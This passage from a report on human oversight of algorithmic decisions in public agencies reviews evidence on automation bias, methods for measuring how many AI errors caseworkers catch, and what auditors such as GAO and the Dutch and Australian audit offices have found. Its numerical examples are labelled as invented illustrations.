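The experiment raises doubts about the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, because participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one despite an explicit warning. But they also had a financial reason to follow it, since the researchers paid them according to how the chosen applicants performed. The generic models predicted performance correctly about 91–92% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests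 ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

The result therefore shows that people may follow a discriminatory recommendation when their incentives favour doing so, not that they are unable to recognise one. A benefits agency should expect something similar if it asks caseworkers to correct unfair refusals but judges them on how many files they close.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

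A single experiment can mislead, so researchers also combine many in a meta-analysis. The latest is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI, up to October 2026. Its results are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

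People working with AI outperformed people working alone (*g* = 0.53). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

AI agents found and selected the studies for this meta-analysis and extracted the data, and the authors checked only small samples of that work. Its main result nevertheless agrees with that of a conventional meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that analysis, people working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but fell short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

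The 2024 analysis also shows when a human reviewer is likely to help. When people were better at the task than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team's experiments show this contrast well because they used the same screens and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
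|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, agencies that adopt AI because it is more accurate than their staff would have trouble relying on those staff to supervise it, which is the problem Green raised.

The results varied greatly between experiments, which also mixed accuracy with speed and quality and seldom studied officials. But both analyses show that an agency has to compare caseworkers who use AI with caseworkers who don't, and also with the AI alone. If it makes only the first comparison, it will probably report a success.

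### Evidence from working agencies

Laboratory participants know that nobody will lose an income if they get an answer wrong. Real reviewers have more at stake and usually know more about the case, so they could do better. But they may also be so busy that they do worse.

The best-known field evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County's child-neglect screening algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff resisted some of the algorithm's erroneous scores. Because these staff were screening real reports as part of their job, the study is better evidence about that office than any laboratory test could be.

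Staff elsewhere may not notice faulty scores. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with the report, but a caseworker who sees only the software's summary of a claim has nothing to compare it with. The screeners also resisted some faulty scores, but that doesn't establish what proportion they caught.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reports that judges in American courts regularly depart from the risk scores they receive, but typically in harmful ways. It also cites experiments in which people showed racial bias in how they used algorithmic advice. A right to override can therefore add disparities that the score did not contain.

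Court records don't always show whether a judge was wrong to override a risk score. If a judge detains someone with a low score, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate it. The judge may also have had a good reason unrelated to the risk being scored. A benefits agency can check its reviewers' decisions more easily, because qualified staff can usually work out afterwards what a claimant was entitled to.

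Field evidence on newer tools is still scarce. *Helping the Helpers* (Digital Government Hub) describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a Yale trial that should run until March 2027. The trial compares a predictive model with existing rules for choosing which SNAP cases to review. It may show which method finds riskier cases, but choosing cases is only part of the process.

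Without measurements, planners have to assume how well reviewers perform. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews that take place before a state pays benefits. In one method, staff searched parts of each file with a high risk score. In another, AI flagged specific discrepancies for review. Combining the two cost about one-seventh as much as using risk scores alone. But Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer corrects 50% of errors in an ordinary check and 80% of errors that AI has correctly flagged. In the simulation, an unsuccessful check also leaves the case unchanged, so reviewers never introduce errors into correct payments.

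Chohlas-Wood varied these figures and reached the same conclusion, and the study does not present them as findings. Still, a state should measure its own figures before it spends money based on the result, and it already has much of the data it needs. Every month, state auditors re-examine a random sample of households that receive SNAP, interview them again and work out the right payment. A state could compare those results with its reviewers' earlier decisions in the same cases. It would need a second sample to find families it had wrongly refused, because the audits cover only households that receive SNAP.

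### How an agency can test its own reviewers

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that governments should use human overseers only when those overseers have proved effective in the case at hand. An agency can test this with methods that researchers already use.

One method is the blind double decision. The agency takes a random sample of cases and gives each to two caseworkers, randomly choosing which one sees the AI output and which decides without it. Neither knows what the other decided. The agency then compares both decisions and the AI output with a reference decision made by someone else.

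Suppose a licensing office does this with 1,000 applications, and its system gets 900 right and 100 wrong.

| Who decides | Right when the system is right (900) | Right when the system is wrong (100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Caseworkers without the output | 810 | 80 | 890 |
| Caseworkers who see the output | 882 | 55 | 937 |

Review is worthwhile here because caseworkers who see the system's output do better than either the system alone or caseworkers who don't see it. They catch 55% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions. The table also shows automation bias, which the catch rate alone would have hidden. Caseworkers decided 80 of the 100 difficult cases correctly without the output, but only 55 with it. The office now knows that its staff can recognise many of these errors, and it can look for a way to present the output that reduces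 this bias.

If the system is accurate, an agency needs many double decisions to find a few errors. It can instead place known errors in the reviewers' normal queue. Testers take closed cases, attach outputs they know to be wrong to some and outputs they know to be right to others, and make the cases look like the day's other work. They intercept the results so that no claimant is affected.

Errors planted to test caseworkers should resemble the ones the system really makes. If testers change an income of $1,200 to $12,000, caseworkers will catch it and the agency will learn nothing useful. It is better to reuse mistakes the system made in an earlier test. The agency should tell staff in advance that it uses test cases, but not which ones they are. It should also be careful about judging individuals, because results from a few cases are imprecise. If a caseworker catches six errors out of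 ten, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50–70%.

Agencies can also look at how long each review took. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes to check a case for income errors, and about seven and a half for a broader check. If a careful check takes five minutes, an approval after 15 seconds deserves a closer look. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly recommends random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

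Governments can use review times to detect cases where no review happened, but not to judge how good a review was. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 seconds without, even though their accuracy differed by 21 percentage points between the two conditions.

### What a low override rate means

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also suggests monitoring override rates, and treats an official who never overrides the system as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. That is a reasonable cause for suspicion only once the official has reviewed enough cases. If 3% of outputs are wrong, an official who reviews 30 cases has a 40% chance of seeing no errors. After 100 cases, the chance is about 5%.

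A low override rate across an office could mean that the system makes few errors or that the staff are inattentive. In a hypothetical example, two offices each review 10,000 outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 300 | 1,500 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 270 | 270 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 18% |
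| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 1,260 |

The two override logs would look the same. Even an inspector who checked every override would find that 90% were right in each office. The offices differ only in the outputs that reviewers accepted, so the agency has to sample those as well.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. The rate might fall because the vendor has improved the model, because staff have grown tired, or because managers have added easier cases to the queue. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good chatbots and bad ones. If reviewers in an office behaved this way, the override rate could stay steady even as the system's accuracy fell sharply.

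### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer who has approved 60 correct outputs in a row will expect the next one to be correct too. Attention lapses, but even an alert reviewer has reason to be less suspicious of the same warning sign when errors are rare.

Suppose a mismatch between two dates appears in 60% of files with a wrong output and 5% of files with a correct one. If 35% of the outputs in a queue are wrong, 1,000 files will include 210 wrong outputs with the mismatch and about 33 correct ones, so an output with the mismatch has an 87% chance of being wrong. If only 3% of outputs are wrong, the mismatch will appear with 18 wrong outputs and about 49 correct ones, and the chance falls to 27%. A reviewer who changes an output only when it is more likely wrong than right will catch 60% of the errors in the first queue and none in the second.

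If a third of the cases in a training exercise contain errors, staff will soon expect them, and the measured catch rate will be higher than in a live queue where 3% of cases contain errors. A test with a realistic error rate needs many more cases, so the agency can either spread it over several months of ordinary work or use a higher error rate and report that the measured catch rate is probably too high.

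A more accurate system may be harder to supervise, because it makes fewer errors and reviewers have less reason to look for them.

### How many wrong decisions remain at the fictional agency

The fictional benefits agency can now calculate how its caseworkers' reviews change the number of errors. As before, all figures are invented. Each year, the agency's tool makes wrong recommendations in 13,000 of 100,000 renewals. In tests, its caseworkers had a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful overturn rate of 2%.

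| Confidence band | Renewals | Wrong recommendations | Errors that review corrects | Errors that review adds | Change in wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 970 | +70 |
| Middle | 30,000 | 4,500 | 2,700 | 510 | −2,190 |
| Low | 20,000 | 7,000 | 4,200 | 260 | −3,940 |
| All | 100,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 1,740 | −6,060 |

If caseworkers review only the middle and low bands, they see 50,000 cases, of which 11,500 have wrong recommendations and 38,500 have correct ones. The wrong decisions that remain are:

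- 4,600 errors that caseworkers miss (40% of 11,500)
- 770 errors that they add (2% of 38,500)
- 1,500 errors in the high band, which nobody reviews.

The total is 6,870 wrong decisions. If caseworkers review all 100,000 cases, they miss 5,200 errors (40% of 13,000) and introduce 1,740 new ones (2% of the 87,000 correct decisions), which makes 6,940. The agency would do twice the work and end up with 70 more wrong decisions.

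The errors that reviewers add are easy to overlook. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) expresses the expected loss from a decision as the probability that the system fails, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the severity of that harm. This usefully separates the quality of the system from the quality of the oversight. But the formula assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails, so it would leave out all 1,740 renewals that the system got right and the agency's caseworkers got wrong.

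The agency should not put much weight on the difference of 70, because its test results suggest that the high band's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.8%. At 3.8%, reviewing the band would remove about 180 wrong decisions a year instead of adding 70. Either way, 50,000 reviews would do very little to reduce wrong decisions, whereas in the low band caseworkers prevent one wrong decision for about every five files they read.

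The calculation also assumes that caseworkers have the same catch rate and wrongful overturn rate in every band, which is probably untrue. If they expect high-band recommendations to be right, they may miss more of the errors there but also overturn fewer correct recommendations. The agency would have to test each band separately to find out whether the rates differ.

The error total also counts every error as equally harmful. If review of the high band mostly corrected wrongful refusals and mostly added wrongful awards, it might be worth doing even though the total rose. The opposite mix would be worse than the total suggests.

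The agency has not yet rerouted the high-band applicants with non-English documents, whose 5,000 renewals a year include about 500 wrong recommendations. At the same rates, caseworkers would correct 300 of those errors and add 90, which would reduce total errors from 6,870 to 6,660.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Many guides recommend that reviewers reach their own decision before they see the AI output. The Los Angeles results suggest how much this might help. On easy questions, caseworkers were right 75% of the time alone and about 30% of the time after a wrong suggestion, so deciding first could preserve many correct answers. On hard questions the figures were 22% and 13%, so it could preserve far fewer. These results don't show that people would keep their first answer after seeing a different one. Spatola provides some indirect support for deciding first. In those experiments, people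 relied more, over time, on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. After relying on a direct-answer system, they were less able to detect even its obvious errors.

Deciding first also takes reviewers as long as handling the case without AI. An agency could reserve it for the low band or for a random share of cases, which would also provide blind decisions for testing.

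Evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's gains over working alone were larger when generative AI explained its answers, but they call this analysis exploratory. Explanations could have this effect by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, and they might persuade people just as well when it is wrong.

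Tests of whether people trust an AI system in the right cases are less encouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports on 12 experts and 180 members of the public who used a prototype that predicts where crime will happen. None of the forms of explanation tested helped them trust it appropriately, and participants often showed confirmation bias. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided.

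A caseworker may get more from a pointer to the evidence than from a list of factors. A link to the payslip and the line the software read gives them something to check, which a label such as "Income: high influence" does not. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word quotations from policy documents for the same reason, though they were still testing whether the quotations improve accuracy. They warn that the approach depends on caseworkers having time to read the quotations.

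The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. The West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training. In Los Angeles, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked specifically for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. An agency could train some caseworkers with examples of its own tool's errors, then plant errors to test whether they catch more than untrained caseworkers do.

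Accountability appears to help reviewers catch errors. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a similar finding. Managers should hold caseworkers responsible for errors in both directions, because a caseworker blamed only for missed errors will start to overturn correct outputs.

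Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person check a finished decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI performed better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the experiments don't prove that dividing the task caused the improvement. In a benefits office, software could extract figures from payslips while a caseworker judged whether two people live as a couple. Each part would need to be tested separately.

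The case for lower caseloads rests mostly on research into time pressure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that time pressure, like task complexity, may increase over-reliance on decision aids. The fictional agency could lower caseloads at no extra cost by no longer reviewing the high band, which would let its caseworkers spend twice as long on each of the other files. If that raised their catch rate from 60% to 70% and the wrongful overturn rate stayed at 2%, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 6,870 to 5,720. The agency could test this by giving a random half of its caseworkers the smaller caseload for three months and placing the same known errors in everyone's queue.

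## What do auditors ask to see, and what have they found?

An agency that tests its own reviewers usually picks the cases, marks the answers and decides what to publish. An auditor can check each of these steps. National audit offices in the Netherlands and Australia have found agencies that could not show that their AI worked as intended. Auditors could use the same powers to find out whether human reviewers correct errors.

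### Who the auditors are

An auditor's independence depends largely on who appoints them and who controls the records they need. The table gives American examples of the two kinds of government auditor.

| Auditor | Who appoints them | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer, such as the one OMB requires for impact assessments | The agency's managers | Whatever the managers share | Nothing |
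| Inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent, at large agencies; the agency head at many smaller ones | The agency's records | Documents from companies, by subpoena |
| National audit office, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates | Records of almost any federal agency | Records, by suing an agency that withholds them |
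| Outside auditor | Usually the agency or its vendor | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing, unless the auditor is a regulator |

An internal reviewer can raise a problem before launch, when it is cheapest to fix, but must report it to the people who set the reviewer's pay. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general legal protection, although the president can remove those appointed by the president if Congress is notified first. GAO works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term.

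*Algorithmic audit*, a paper by the DRCF, a group of four British digital regulators, notes that regulators and researchers can audit a system on their own initiative. Researchers and journalists who do this depend on what the agency gives them, and few agencies would be as open as Amsterdam was with Smart Check.

These auditors normally cannot order an agency to change its review level. They publish findings and recommendations, and managers, ministers or legislators decide whether to act on them.

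### What GAO asks about human supervision

In June 2021, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a framework of 31 practices on governance, data, performance and monitoring, each with questions for auditors to ask and evidence for them to collect. GAO treated a practice as important if at least two independent sources said it was, and then asked experts to check the list. The framework therefore reflects expert agreement, and GAO did not test whether agencies that follow the practices make fewer mistakes.

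Under Practice 3.9, agencies should decide how much human supervision a system needs, with more where its output could affect people's civil rights, and write procedures to match. Auditors ask how the agency chose that level of supervision, what its procedures are and how far staff follow them.

Auditors should collect evidence that includes test plans, operating documents and assessments of how the workload is divided between people and the AI system. An auditor can use a workload assessment to refute some promises about review. Suppose an office has eight reviewers who together check 12,000 AI outputs a month, and each spends 130 hours a month on this work. They have an average of 5.2 minutes per case. If the office's own manual describes a check that takes ten minutes, the reviewers can't be doing it in every case.

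GAO also tells auditors to assess whether the system gives the human accurate and interpretable information. This would expose a procedure in which clerks see only the software's summary of a file. However, GAO tells auditors to judge whether the degree of human involvement is appropriate by interviewing developers, designers, programme managers and test users. Those people can explain why the agency chose its procedure, but most have an interest in defending it, and they may not know how many errors it catches.

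Practice 3.3 gives firmer evidence about the software because auditors run test cases through the model themselves and check its accuracy, errors and confidence. If they had reference decisions for the same cases, they could calculate the error rate at each confidence level without relying on the agency's figures.

The monitoring practices can help an agency decide when its evidence is out of date. GAO distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from model drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right prediction. Data drift occurs, for example, when more self-employed people start applying for a benefit. If the legislature changes how their income counts, the result is model drift, because the same application may now need a different answer. GAO wants agencies to set an acceptable range for both kinds of drift and to document what they do when a system goes outside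 that range. An agency could set a similar limit for its reviewers and, for example, retrain them if their catch rate falls below 60%.

Before an agency extends a system to new places or uses, it should also identify the conditions that make this appropriate. Participants in GAO's 2020 expert forum warned that a system that works in one region may fail in another. Reviewers may not perform as well in a second office either, since its staff may be less experienced or its caseload heavier.

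GAO does not specify an acceptable level of performance, because it considers that level specific to each use. An auditor who applies practice 3.9 therefore has to judge the agency against its own target, and an agency without a target is harder to fault. One forum participant suggested that an agency might use a high level of human supervision when testing can't establish that a system is robust. That is reasonable only if someone has tested how well the supervisors catch the system's errors.

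### The audit offices' joint guide

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote the guide *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2020 because public auditors had little guidance on the subject, and updated it in 2023. The German audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, calls it the first internationally agreed paper of its kind in its announcement, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The five offices drew on pilot audits, scientific research and their experience auditing ordinary software projects, and included a catalogue of audit questions.

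The guide treats a model as part of a larger computer system, so auditors may also need to examine the software and databases around it. This matters for human review because a model can produce the right answer while a faulty screen shows the caseworker an outdated one. GAO cites the guide when it suggests testing a system's accuracy separately for each demographic group.

Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office, combined the guide with a Dutch audit framework to write the questions in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. Auditors ask whether the agency has defined who is responsible for what, and whether staff apply those roles in practice. They also ask whether the agency assesses risks at fixed intervals, and whether those assessments cover the application, the surrounding IT, data preparation and the processes that the application maps. If an agency relies on caseworkers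 to catch errors, an auditor will probably count their work among those processes. But an auditor could get satisfactory answers to all these questions without learning what share of errors the caseworkers catch.

### Is there enough evidence that "a caseworker reviews every case"?

American government auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. Its latest revision applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The rules on evidence, in GAO's *Requirements*, say that it must be sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. It is appropriate if it meets three conditions:

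- Relevance: it has a logical connection with the question.
- Validity: it represents what it is supposed to represent.
- Reliability: it gives consistent results, and others can verify it.

Suppose an agency tells its auditor that a caseworker reviews every case. The auditor has to test the words "every case" and "reviews" separately.

The main difficulty in checking a claim about "every case" is getting enough evidence. If an auditor opens 60 random files and finds a sign-off in each, up to about 5% of all files could still lack one, at the usual 95% confidence level. In an agency that makes 40,000 decisions a year, that would be up to about 2,000 decisions. If the auditor checks 300 files and all have a sign-off, the upper limit falls to about 1%. If the agency keeps electronic logs, the auditor can check all 40,000 decisions by computer.

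The main difficulty in showing that somebody "reviews" cases is validity. A sign-off shows that somebody used an account to close a case, not that they read the file. A full log of 40,000 sign-offs is no more valid as evidence of reading than a log of 40, since GAO warns that a large volume of evidence does not compensate for a lack of validity.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
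| A manager's statement | The agency intends caseworkers to review every case | The manager has an interest in the answer |
| A workflow chart | The agency designed a review step | Staff may skip it |
| The sign-off log | Somebody closed each case | It can't distinguish a check from a click |
| Private interviews with caseworkers | How they work under normal pressure | They may overestimate their own care |
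| Watching caseworkers at their desks | What a review involves | People take more care when someone is watching |
| A sample of cases that the auditor has decided again | How many final decisions are wrong | The auditor's answers may also contain errors |

GAO generally considers evidence more reliable when auditors obtain it by their own observation or calculation, and it prefers testimony from people who can speak freely. In Poland, some managers discouraged advisers from overriding the algorithm, and the advisers probably would not have told an auditor this in front of those managers.

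When evidence falls short, auditors can look for corroboration, narrow the question, disclose the weakness or report it as a finding. An auditor with only a sign-off log could report that the agency records a sign-off for every case but has no evidence of how carefully caseworkers check the cases. That would be more useful to the public than saying that the agency has human oversight.

### Nine Dutch algorithms, then 433 systems

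In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit developed a framework for auditing algorithms. The framework sets standards for governance, privacy, the model and its data, and it covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, according to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. It could therefore apply to a fixed formula like Robodebt's, which OMB's rules probably would not cover.

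The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a framework of basic requirements. *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that can check whether a woman applying for rent allowance is entitled to it. Three algorithms met all the requirements, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and inadequate control over the algorithms' performance and effects. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings.

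Inadequate control over performance is the finding most relevant to human review. An agency that doesn't know how often its algorithm is wrong can't tell its reviewers what to look for or calculate what share of the errors they catch. Three of the nine algorithms passed, but nine is too few to estimate a pass rate for the whole government.

Two years later the court did a broader but less detailed study, asking 70 government organisations about their AI. It published the results in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, including 167 experiments. For more than half of the systems, they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The court concluded that the government did not know whether many of the systems worked as intended. Only 5% of them appeared in the public Algorithm Register, so outsiders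 had little chance of checking.

The organisations rated most of their own systems as minimal risk. In *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that they had an incentive to do this because minimal-risk systems don't have to meet all the requirements. American agencies have the same incentive to decide that a system is not high-impact. Irrgang also thought that many systems used for internal operations carried few risks and were already making government more efficient, so a low rating is not suspicious in itself. An auditor can check the rating by asking what happens to a member of the public when the system is wrong.

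Problems with Dutch algorithms continue to surface. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors disclosed that the probation service had used error-ridden algorithms to assess whether prisoners were likely to reoffend, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

### What auditors found at Australia's tax office

The Australian National Audit Office published a more detailed audit in February 2025, its first in a new line of work on AI governance. It examined the Australian Taxation Office, which was using 43 AI models of its own in May 2024. The auditors looked closely at 14 models that the tax office had launched since July 2023 and a group of models that select tax returns with doubtful claims for work expenses. They read emails and records, met officials, had staff walk them through the systems and analysed some of the models. The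 audit cost about A$893,000.

The tax office had said that a human always makes the decisions that affect its clients. The auditors agreed that none of the 43 models makes fully automated decisions. Their three criteria covered governance, model development and monitoring, but not how often tax officers notice that a model is wrong.

The auditors concluded that the arrangements were only "partly effective". Several of their findings affect how far anyone could rely on the officers' review:

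- The office had not completed the required ethics assessments for 74% of its models.
- It had no evidence that it regularly monitored the performance of the 14 newer models after launch.
- It provided no evidence that it had assessed bias and fairness while developing those 14 models.
- Some staff who changed a model's code also reviewed their own changes.

The work-expense models show why monitoring matters. During the design phase, the share of tax returns correctly chosen for audit was 19 percentage points higher with the new model than with the old method. Once the models were in use, the office's reports did not include the old results as a baseline, so readers could not tell whether the gain had lasted. Amsterdam's Smart Check had lost a similar advantage once it went into use.

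The auditors also found that officers had signed quality checklists stating that all 33 design documents for the 14 models were "reviewed and accepted", although there was no evidence of approval for 15 of them. The tax office replied that staff finalise these documents when they deliver a model and may record updates elsewhere. Some approvals may therefore have existed, but the checklists alone were not reliable evidence of them.

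The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. It was working on a system for monitoring its models by December 2026. The audit office has since listed the tax office's data governance as a possible subject for another audit, in *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*.

### Similar gaps in other countries

Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve audit offices compared their governments' readiness for AI, using more than 92 questions on nine topics. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices, reports that governments often lack consistent monitoring of their AI projects. The measures they do have tend to cover efficiency more than service quality or model performance. An agency that measures only hours saved will count quick approvals by reviewers as a success.

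All the countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half reported having published guidelines. The auditors found that ethics often remained a matter of principle, without "consistent, testable assurance". Much of this evidence came from a questionnaire, and some offices could not get an answer to every question. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what governments have set up than of how well it works.

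In the United States, the inspector general found that impact assessments were missing at the Internal Revenue Service. This finding was also about records, and it would take a different audit to learn whether anyone corrects the AI's mistakes.

### Four tests of a review procedure

Auditors have methods that would answer that question. In an invented example, a childcare subsidy office made 40,000 decisions with the help of AI last year. It claims that a caseworker reviewed every case before the decision took effect and that 3% of final decisions were wrong.

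The auditor starts with the list of decision letters, then looks for the AI output and the caseworker's sign-off in each case. An auditor who starts with the sign-off log will miss the cases that nobody signed. Here, 1,200 decisions have no sign-off, and another 700 have one dated after the letter went out. Nearly 5% of applicants therefore got a decision that no caseworker had reviewed.

The Yellow Book recommends describing a problem by its criteria, condition, cause and effect. In this case:

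- The criterion is the office's promise to review every case before the decision takes effect.
- The condition is that it didn't do so in 1,900 cases.
- The cause might be a bulk-approval button that supervisors use when a backlog builds up.
- The effect depends on how many of those decisions were wrong, so the auditor has to check some of them.

**Compare review time with the complexity of the case.** A caseworker who reads the file should generally need longer for a thick one.

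| Documents in the file | Cases signed off | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 21,000 | 41 seconds |
| 4–10 | 13,000 | 43 seconds |
| More than 10 | 4,800 | 40 seconds |

These times suggest that caseworkers are looking at the same screen in every case and not opening the documents. There could be an innocent explanation, such as software that highlights the one page that matters, so the auditor should ask caseworkers to show how they work. The auditor should also use logs from before the office knew about the audit, because caseworkers may slow down once they hear of it.

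**Auditors can have a sample of cases decided again.** The auditor draws 200 cases at random from all 40,000 and gives them to qualified staff from elsewhere, who see neither the AI output nor the caseworker's decision. They judge 16 of the final decisions, or 8%, to be wrong. The true rate is plausibly between about 5% and 13%. If it were 3%, as the office claims, fewer than one in a thousand such samples would contain 16 or more errors.

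The logs can then show where the 16 errors came from. If caseworkers had accepted a wrong output in 11 cases and wrongly changed a correct one in the other five, the office would have two problems to fix. The monthly state audits of SNAP cases work in a similar way.

**Auditors check when the agency chose its threshold** if it reviews only flagged cases. They compare the date managers approved the threshold with the date of the first test results, and ask whether staff ran other tests that they left out. If managers approved the threshold on 3 March and the results file dates from 20 February, they could have known the results when they set it.

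Auditors need records whose dates they can trust. At Australia's tax office, version-control software kept old copies of the models' code, but staff with editing access could change some of the reports describing those models without anyone's approval. If an auditor can't establish the order of events, the best remedy is to test the threshold on a new random sample.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

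Critics worry that an agency can pass an audit by producing the right documents. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, argues that audits will hold anyone to account only if it is clear who conducts them, what they examine, why and how. The term "audit-washing" suggests that a weak audit can make a bad system look sound. Agencies may use the word "audit" for either a form that their staff filled in or a review by independent experts with access to the data.

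The Australian audit gives these critics some support. Its seven recommendations concern matters such as responsibilities, risk controls, ethics assessments, procedures and record-keeping. The tax office could carry out all of them and still not know whether its officers improve on the models' suggestions.

But the audit also shows why documents are worth checking. By comparing records, the auditors found that the quality checklists did not match the approvals. The lack of monitoring was a failure, whatever its cause. An audit office can also examine documents from dozens of systems in the time it would take to test one or two, and missing documents are a reasonable guide to which systems to test.

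Auditors are also limited by a lack of skills. Australia's Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office would focus on governance while it learned to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice. Every country in the European comparison reported a shortage of AI experts. However, to find out whether caseworkers catch errors, an auditor mainly needs other caseworkers. If two people each reviewed the same 200 files, at half an hour per file and A$100 an hour, the work would cost A$20,000, or about 2% of what the Australian audit cost. Interviews with claimants or disagreements over difficult cases would add to the cost.

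Deciding cases again addresses most of the criticism about paperwork, because an agency can't improve the result by writing a better manual. Staff also can't prepare if the auditor samples decisions the agency has already made.

However, this method misses any mistake that the auditor's own staff would also make. If they had re-decided Robodebt cases using the department's rules, they would have confirmed the debts. Auditors therefore have to use the law as their standard and check that the agency's instructions comply with it before they re-decide any cases.

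An audit of last year's decisions provides little assurance once the vendor has replaced the model or the agency has halved its review team. National auditors can't return to every agency each year, so they should also check that the agency repeats the test itself, and compare a few of the agency's answers with their own.

### Vendor secrecy and missing logs

Auditors often cannot see how an AI system works. GAO says this is because some software is inherently hard to understand and some vendors keep the workings of their software secret for commercial reasons. Participants in a GAO forum wanted agencies to give assessors the test results, the change logs and a copy of the model or its code. An agency can do that only if its contract with the vendor allows it.

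Secrecy about the model is less of an obstacle to auditing human review than to auditing the model itself. The agency can hold or produce everything the auditor needs to calculate a catch rate. The auditor doesn't need to know why the model makes errors to establish, for example, that caseworkers miss 60% of them. Secrecy matters more when the agency wants to fix the problem, or when the vendor changes the model without telling anyone and the auditor can't work out which version produced which output.

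Missing logs are a bigger problem. If a system overwrites the AI's recommendation whenever a caseworker changes it, an auditor can still decide cases again to find out how many final decisions are wrong, but can't tell whether caseworkers corrected most of the AI's errors or introduced the ones that remain. Running the old cases through the model again might recover the recommendations, if the same version and the data it used at the time still exist. The Australian auditors found that the tax office had not documented well enough how to reproduce its models' results.

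According to GAO's forum, some organisations avoid recording characteristics such as race because they fear liability under discrimination law. Without this data, an auditor can't easily check whether reviewers miss more of the errors that affect one group.

If the agency hasn't kept these logs, the auditor can report this as a control weakness and ask the agency to start keeping them. The auditor could return after three months and test the new cases. The agency may never be able to show what its reviewers contributed to earlier decisions.

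## What should the written record contain?

An agency that writes down its reasons when it chooses a review level can avoid many of the problems auditors find. The record should let an outsider start from the test results, follow each step of the reasoning, and either arrive at the same review level or find the step they disagree with.

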